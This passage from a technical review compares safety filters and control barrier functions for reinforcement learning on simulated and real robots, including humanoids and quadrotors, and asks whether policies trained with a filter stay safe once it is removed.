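Both filters acted on task policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, so the agent earned no further reward in it. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which maximises reward subject to a limit on expected costs. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle. Oh and colleagues present most of the results as learning curves, so the table gives zeros and rankings.

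| Method | Violations, Goal | Return, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | 0 | Similar to SAC or better | 0 | Clearly the highest |
| Value-based filter | Fewer than both baselines | Almost equal to the rollout-based filter | Fewer than both baselines | Similar to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Similar to the filtered agents | Most | Similar to the value-based filter |
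| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very little |

CPO matched the other methods on Goal when it trained for longer. On Circle, it reached about the level of SAC but stayed below the agent with the rollout-based filter. The comparison is not quite even, because CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and the others had 256.

The zero violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal, without protection because the filter did not yet exist. The rollout-based filter also made its predictions with a simulator of the same simulated car. On a real robot, the predictions would contain errors. The value-based filter's threshold also needed tuning, and Oh and colleagues chose the setting with the highest return and fewest violations.

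The rollout-based filter sped up learning considerably on Circle but less on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward on Circle drives the agent towards danger. Driving faster earns more reward but makes the car more likely to cross the wall, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training on unsafe attempts. The filter replaces these with safe driving that the agent can learn from. On Goal, the shortest path from many starting points avoids all the obstacles, so the filter has less to prevent.

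This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The value-based filter also prevented many violations on Circle but did not speed up learning as much. Episode length may also have contributed, since a violation ended the unfiltered agent's episode while the agent with the rollout-based filter kept driving. An experiment that let unfiltered episodes continue after a violation could separate the two effects.

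The experiments support the practical claim that filtered agents can perform well, but they do not directly test the theorem. Nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks, so Oh and colleagues compare their agents with other trained agents. The rollout-based filter also isn't the perfect filter the theorem assumes, because it rejects any action after which its particular fallback policy would fail to stop in time. The filtered agent's higher return on Circle is an effect of training. An ideal unfiltered agent could choose the same actions and earn at least as much, so SAC alone must not have found the best policy.

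### Attainable and learned performance

Oh and colleagues call the view that filtering inevitably limits performance a misconception, and they cite the projection paper by Gros and colleagues as one of its sources. But the theorem by Oh and colleagues is about the best policy available under an ideal filter, while the work by Gros and colleagues on distorted gradients is about whether training finds that policy.

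Gros and colleagues found that Q-learning loses performance when it chooses the best unrestricted action and then projects it onto the safe set. This happens because the learned values ignore the correction. Values learned for the filtered process include the correction, so an accurate critic gives the best safe action the highest value. Action aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, can still keep training from finding that best action.

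Poor performance under a filter can come from an overly restrictive filter or from inadequate training. An engineer can tell them apart by running a simple handwritten controller through the same filter. If the filter blocks the robot at the gap, the safe set or margin is too restrictive, and more training will not help. If the handwritten controller gets through and collects more reward than the learned policy, the filter permits a better policy than the one training produced.

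### Adapting α

Changing $\alpha$ is the simplest way to make a barrier filter less conservative, because the safe set stays the same. Even a value that varies over time preserves the basic guarantee. If $\dot h \ge -\alpha(t)\,h$ at every moment, then

$$h(t) \ \ge\ h(0)\, \exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t \alpha(\tau)\,d\tau\Big) ,$$

which stays positive for any bounded $\alpha(t)$ if $h(0)$ is positive. The guarantee still requires the filter's program to have a solution at every moment, which limits how large $\alpha$ can be if $h$ ignores the actuators' limits.

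The shape of $\alpha$ matters as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues' review of barrier functions describes a move from straight lines to power, logarithmic and exponential functions, which let the strictness vary with the state. For the robot approaching the shelf, a speed limit of $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$ reduces the travel time from 7.0 to 5.6 seconds and the strongest braking from 1 to 0.5 m/s². The square root is infinitely steep at zero, which violates the continuity condition of the safety proof, so a designer would have to replace the part of the curve near zero with a straight line.

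Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, use reinforcement learning to choose the function $\alpha$, which can be a neural network. Their controller plans several steps ahead under a barrier constraint, and learning also adjusts the planner. In simulations of a point mass among fixed and moving obstacles, this improved performance while the system remained safe.

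A single function still has to suit every situation. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, therefore adjust the settings while the robot moves:

1. The computer samples candidate settings close to the current one.
2. Three neural networks predict the risk and progress that each candidate would bring over the next stretch of motion.
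3. The computer rejects candidates on which the networks disagree too much. It also rejects a candidate if any network predicts too high an average risk in the worst 5% of outcomes.
4. From those that remain, it picks the candidate with the best predicted progress.

The networks learn from simulated runs, some of which end in collisions. Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated ground vehicles, quadrotors and a vertical-takeoff aircraft. They report that it was less conservative than fixed settings and failed less often than aggressive ones. Collisions and unsolvable programs still occurred, but rarely.

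The proof assumes that the robot's settings are valid over each prediction period, but the networks only estimate whether they are. Kim and colleagues calibrate the limit on disagreement so that at least 95% of runs similar to the training data stay below it. This limits how often the method rejects familiar situations, but not how many harmful settings it accepts.

Zhao and colleagues add that tuning cannot fully solve the problem when several barrier functions conflict with one another or with the actuators' limits. Tuning also cannot get a robot through a gap that the safe set excludes.

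### Enlarging the safe set

A larger safe set can restore actions that no choice of $\alpha$ would allow. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) enlarges the set by starting a reachability calculation from a barrier function that is valid but too cautious. Each round is at least as safe as the one before, so the filter can use the intermediate results while the set is still growing. The calculation needs a grid of states, so it suits only systems with few state variables.

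*Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) trains a neural network to estimate the difference between a conservative, hand-designed barrier function and one that covers more of the true safe set. The learned function may be wrong during training, so a predictive controller keeps the system safe until training ends. The resulting controllers were less conservative for a point mass and for a ball rolling on a beam.

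Yun and colleagues measured this cost most clearly. Replacing a hand-designed fallback policy with a learned one roughly halved position errors without any loss of safety. For the wheeled vehicle, their measure of recoverable states rose from 0.23 to 0.33, but speed error also rose, from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s. The reward gave more weight to sideways accuracy, so the agent used its extra freedom to improve that instead of speed tracking.

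For the quadrotor, the largest gain was near the ceiling, where the share of states from which the fallback policy could recover rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The reference path ran through this region, and Yun and colleagues attribute the better tracking to the larger safe set there.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) enlarges the safe set while the task policy is still learning. In its experiment, a simulated pendulum earns the most reward when it rests 0.8 radians from upright. Holding it there takes less than half the available torque, so the position is safe. But the filter began with two handmade fallback policies, one for resting upright and one for resting horizontally, and the safe set from these policies did not include the best position.

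Rabiee and Safari add a neural network as a third fallback policy. At each step, the computer simulates all three policies and calculates the safety margin with which each would bring the pendulum to a known safe region. The barrier function is a smooth approximation of the largest margin. An untrained network has a poor margin, so the filter relies on the other two policies at first. The network's training reward is its own margin, so the safe set grows as the network improves.

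After 100 episodes of training, the set had grown to include the best position. The agent with the growing set received more reward than the one with the fixed set, and neither violated the constraints during training. SAC without a filter violated them several times. This pendulum has only two state variables and an exact model. Rabiee and Safari also deliberately placed the best position outside the initial set, so the experiment does not show how often a filter's safe set limits an agent's performance.

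## Training with a filter and running without it

The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a policy that runs with the same filter it trained with, but engineers often remove the filter after training or add one only then.

A policy that is optimal with a filter can be unsafe without it. Suppose the car starts at rest 5 m from the wall and earns more reward the sooner it gets there. The filter uses the maximal safe set and leaves every safe action unchanged. An optimal policy is then to propose full acceleration all the time. The car speeds up for 2.5 m, the filter brakes it over the remaining 2.5 m, and it stops at the wall after 3.2 seconds, the shortest time possible for a safe policy. Without the filter, the same policy drives the car into the wall at 4.5 m/s, because it was never rewarded during training for proposing to brake.

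### Four arrangements

| Filter in training | Filter in operation | What is guaranteed | What the policy learns about the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Only what penalties and failures teach it |
| Yes | No | Safety in training | Little, unless training also penalises unsafe proposals |
| No | Yes | Safety in operation | Nothing about the filter's corrections |
| Yes | Yes | Safety in both | How to earn reward through the filter, possibly by relying on it |

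Each guarantee assumes that the filter's model matches the machine and that its optimization problem always has a solution. Most humanoids and many drones learn in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware, so a filter used only during that training is valuable only for what the policy learns from it.

### Filters added after training

A policy trained without a filter proposes the action that earned the most reward in unrestricted training. If that action exceeds the filter's limit, the policy keeps proposing it and the filter keeps blocking it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the result as chattering, a jerky back-and-forth motion that wastes effort and lowers performance.

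*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) examines this conflict on a humanoid that imitates prescribed movements. In one test, the movement would put the robot's hand where a basketball is. The filter holds the hand back, which leaves a gap between its actual and intended positions. The policy has learned to close such gaps, so it reaches forward again.

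The filter's corrections change the torques throughout the body and put the robot in postures that were rare in training. The policy's recovery actions can conflict with a second constraint, and the filter then alters those too. The policy also cannot adjust for the ball in advance, because its inputs do not include the ball's position, so it proposes the same action whether the ball is slightly to the left or to the right of the hand's path.

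Mohnot and colleagues ran this test on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with the filter on. Operators had to stop five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently, and on average it violated the constraint 47% of the time. The filter could not guarantee safety because its program contained slack and its model of the robot was imperfect.

A filter added after training does less harm when the policy already respects most of the limits. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) added a filter to a walking policy for the Unitree H1 humanoid. During training, breaking a limit on joint position or torque could end the episode, so the policy had learned to avoid this. On uneven ground in simulation, the filter did not significantly change how long the robot kept going. On a real robot arm that moved between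 two targets within its limits, the filter changed the path by less than half a millimetre.

### Quadrotors trained with a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes that prepare a policy for its filter:

1. The filter corrects every action during training, while the algorithm learns from the proposed one.
2. The reward includes the squared penalty on corrections, with weight $w$.
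3. Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

In one study, PPO was trained with a predictive safety filter on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor with twelve state variables. The quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted region, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The highest possible return was 250. Every version was trained with five random seeds and evaluated from 100 safe starting points.

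| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Rate of change of inputs, filter on | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $w = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $w = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $w = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
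| All three changes, $w = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter late lowers the return by a tenth and makes the motor commands change about twice as fast as those of the agent with $w = 1$ (first row). A simple penalty for violations prevents much of this degradation without any filter in training. The best filtered agent beats the best penalised one by 2%, which is small compared with the standard deviations of about 14 points.

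The difference during training is much larger. The few remaining violations came from slack in the filter's program. No version violated the constraints in the final tests with the filter on. Neither constrained policy optimisation nor the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues converged on these tasks.

With the filter and safe starts, the agent also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. However, each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve an optimization problem. The method therefore helps most when experience is hard to collect, as on a real robot.

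The agents with $w = 0.1$ and $w = 1$ depended on the filter, and their returns collapsed without it. With $w = 10$, the return stayed the same on average but varied widely. Even these policies broke the constraints once the filter was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

They then took policies trained in simulation and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The agent trained without a filter or penalty had a return of 263.5, while the agent trained with all three changes and $w = 1$ had a return of 316.1. But an agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 and no filter reached 311.7 and flew more smoothly. For these flights, the filter assumed a model error of at most 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treated errors above the assumed bound as outliers, so the filter's formal guarantee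 did not cover them.

### The training filter and reward in *CBF-RL*

*CBF-RL* (Caltech, October 2025, revised March 2026) presents a method for training policies intended to run without a filter. During training, a filter corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for proposing them.

The filter ignores most of the robot's dynamics. It uses a reduced model with a few coordinates $q$, such as the robot's position on the floor, and treats their velocity $v$ as the action. This model has no drift, so the usual closed form for a single constraint needs only $h$ and its gradient to turn the proposed velocity $v_{\text{policy}}$ into the executed one, $v_{\text{safe}}$. The computation is so small that the team could filter 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. The additional reward is

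$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\nabla h^{\top} v_{\text{policy}} + \alpha h,\ 0\big) + \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) - 1 .$$

The first term is the amount by which the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and proposes to drive straight at it at 1 m/s. The filter slows it to 0.5 m/s. The first term is −0.5 and the second is −0.63, so the robot loses 1.13 points. If it had proposed 0.6 m/s, it would have lost 0.14 points.

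When $h$ is a distance, both terms depend on the excess speed. The first term is still useful because its slope stays constant up to the limit, whereas the slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero there.

### The bound for small time steps

The filter imposes the continuous-time barrier condition, but the simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. The Caltech team proved a bound on the resulting error for a single integrator, a robot whose position changes by exactly $v\,\Delta t$ in each step. If the executed velocity always satisfies the condition, and $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is at most 1, then

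$$h(q_k) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) \ -\ \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t} .$$

The first part is the decay that the discrete-time barrier condition allows. In the second part, $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as linear over one step. This error shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, so the second part approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has to stay inside a disc of radius 1 m, with $h = 1 - \lVert q \rVert^2$ and $\alpha = 1$. The error in one step is at most $\Delta t^2$, so the second part is $\Delta t$. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot could leave the disc by up to 4.9 cm. With steps of 0.01 s, the upper end of the range the team considers typical, it could leave by up to 5 mm.

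The proof does not extend to a humanoid, because momentum prevents it from changing its velocity instantly. The proof also requires a smooth $h$, but the navigation experiment uses the smallest of several distances, which is not smooth where two obstacles are equally close.

The condition on the executed velocity further limits the result, because the filter enforces it during training and nothing enforces it after the filter is removed. The theorem therefore supports using a continuous-time filter in a simulator but gives no guarantee for the policy the robot finally runs.

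### Navigation with and without the filter

The team measured how removing the filter affected a simulated robot that sets its own velocity and has to reach a goal among obstacles. The start, goal and obstacle positions were random. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
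| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

An agent trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained without one. Adding the barrier reward prevented most of this loss, but the failure rate still rose from 1.0% with the filter to 7.3% without it.

Most of the safety that remains after the filter is removed seems to come from the reward. In tests without a filter, the agent trained with both the filter and the reward did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the reward alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%) when random noise disturbed the robot's velocity, so training with the filter may make the policy more robust. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

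### Obstacles and stairs without a filter

The team then trained policies for the legs of a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter or further training.

For obstacle avoidance, the reduced model treats the robot as a disc that moves across the floor. A camera on the robot locates the obstacles, which the computer approximates as cylinders. When an operator's command pointed straight at an obstacle, the robot changed its own velocity and went round it.

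For stairs, the barrier function is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so the filter slows the foot before its toe hits the step. The simulator provides the exact position of every step, but the real robot could not see the stairs and had to infer them from its joints and balance. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and outdoor concrete stairs. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where the robot caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the *CBF-RL* changes.

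These runs are demonstrations without success rates. The stair policy's training also included a foot-clearance reward adjusted to the height of the next step and a penalty for hitting things with the swinging foot, so the barrier terms may not account for the whole improvement.

### Computing limits and noisy sensors

The Caltech team gives two practical reasons for removing the filter. A humanoid has little computing power to spare, and a filter that receives a wrong estimate of the robot's state will make wrong corrections.

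Computing time is now a weak reason to run a single robot without its filter. The filter of Muraccioli and colleagues enforces limits on position, speed, torque and self-collision for the 19 joints of the H1. Its full cycle takes about 0.35 ms on a laptop-class processor, which is 14% of the time available at 400 updates per second. The filters in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) run at well above the policy's frequency, even on small onboard computers.

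Computing time and communication are still concerns for teams of robots, because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the team's size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report that solving one joint program for 20 robots took 16.9 ms, a third of their control period. The program also needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step.

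Noise is a better reason than missing information to remove the filter after training. A filter for the stairs would need the position of the next riser, which the G1 could not see. The policy could still learn a way of stepping that works on many different stairs, but removing the filter doesn't restore the missing information, since the policy has to act on the same sensors.

*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) investigated this limit with a G1 robot that dodges balls. A ball arrives in about 0.6 seconds, and the robot must keep its whole body clear of the ball without falling. In simulation, a whole-body filter given the ball's exact position and velocity protected the robot best. Performance declined when the same barrier was used only to guide training and the policy had to rely on a fixed camera. A simpler barrier reward worked better with the camera. The real robot used the policy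 trained with that reward, without a filter, and succeeded on 95% of throws.

This is impressive given that a filter would have no accurate ball position to use. But it still means one failure in 20 throws, which would be unacceptable with a dangerous object such as a forklift.

### A conditional bound for a policy without a filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tried to recover some assurance of safety after the filter is removed. When they trained a soft actor-critic policy with a filter and then switched the filter off, the policy collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had hidden the consequences of the unsafe actions the policy proposed and had kept states close to a collision out of the data.

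The method therefore uses only executed actions when it learns from the robots' experience. It also generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, so that no robot has to enter such states. It runs the training filter on each one and trains the policy to imitate the corrections.

Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy's action violates the barrier condition. For robots that set their own velocity and start in the safe set, if $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then

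$$h(x_t) \ \ge\ -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} \quad \text{at every step } t .$$

Small errors therefore do not add up over time. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a 10 cm margin around each obstacle, the policy can exceed the permitted approach speed by almost 10 cm/s at every step without a collision.

Nobody can check $\nu$ in advance for every state the robots will visit. Gadipudi and colleagues instead use the training loss to bound the probability of a collision, assuming that the training states cover those the robots will meet in operation. A filter does not need this assumption because it checks each action in the robots' current state.

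In simulation, policies that sensed only nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with one or three robots. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting. On the same scenes, *CBF-RL* had collisions in at most 0.3% of episodes with a single robot that set its own velocity, and in 3% to 4% when the robot had momentum. With three robots, its collision rate reached 67%, although its Caltech developers had not designed it for teams. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew up to five real Crazyflie drones at once without a filter.

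### Robots that keep the filter running

On the real H1, the filter of Muraccioli and colleagues reduced violations of the robot's limits from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. All the remaining violations were of joint speed limits. No violations occurred with the filter in simulation, so errors in the model and in the estimated forces probably explain the difference. The robot's mass in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kg before the team corrected it.

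The filter enforces only the limits written into it. When the simulated H1 received aggressive speed commands, the filter prevented every limit violation, but the robot still fell in every trial. On uneven ground, the constraints sometimes conflicted and the program had no solution, so the robot had to switch to damping its joints or to the unfiltered policy with limited torque.

Mohnot and colleagues reduced the conflict between policy and filter by training the humanoid's policy further with the filter on. They gave the policy inputs that describe the nearest constraint and recent corrections, and they penalized unsafe proposals, large corrections and slack. The table gives the percentage of time that two tracking policies spent in violation in simulated tests, all with the filter on.

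| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8 | 20.5 |
| With the filter | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| With the filter and constraint inputs | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| With the filter, inputs and penalties | 1.7 | 11.3 |

Giving each policy information about the constraint helped more than the penalties did. On the real G1, the full method cut TWIST2's time in violation from 47% to 8%, and operators did not have to stop any of the ten trials. Operators never had to stop SONIC, with or without the method. Its time in violation fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but its average position error more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

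Training for safety and filtering in operation also complement each other in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026). On a simulated Digit biped, a safety reward alone reduced the violation score from 1.0 to 0.13, a filter alone reduced it to 0.23, and the two together reduced it to zero. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* likewise keep using their training filter in operation, and their policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

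An engineer who can run a filter can therefore train with the *CBF-RL* method and still keep the filter. In the navigation test, the barrier reward did not reduce success with the filter on, and it raised the success rate from 38.7% to 92.7% with the filter off. This makes the reward a useful backup if the filter fails. For the simulated quadrotor, raising the correction penalty from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2% and greatly reduced the policy's dependence on the filter.
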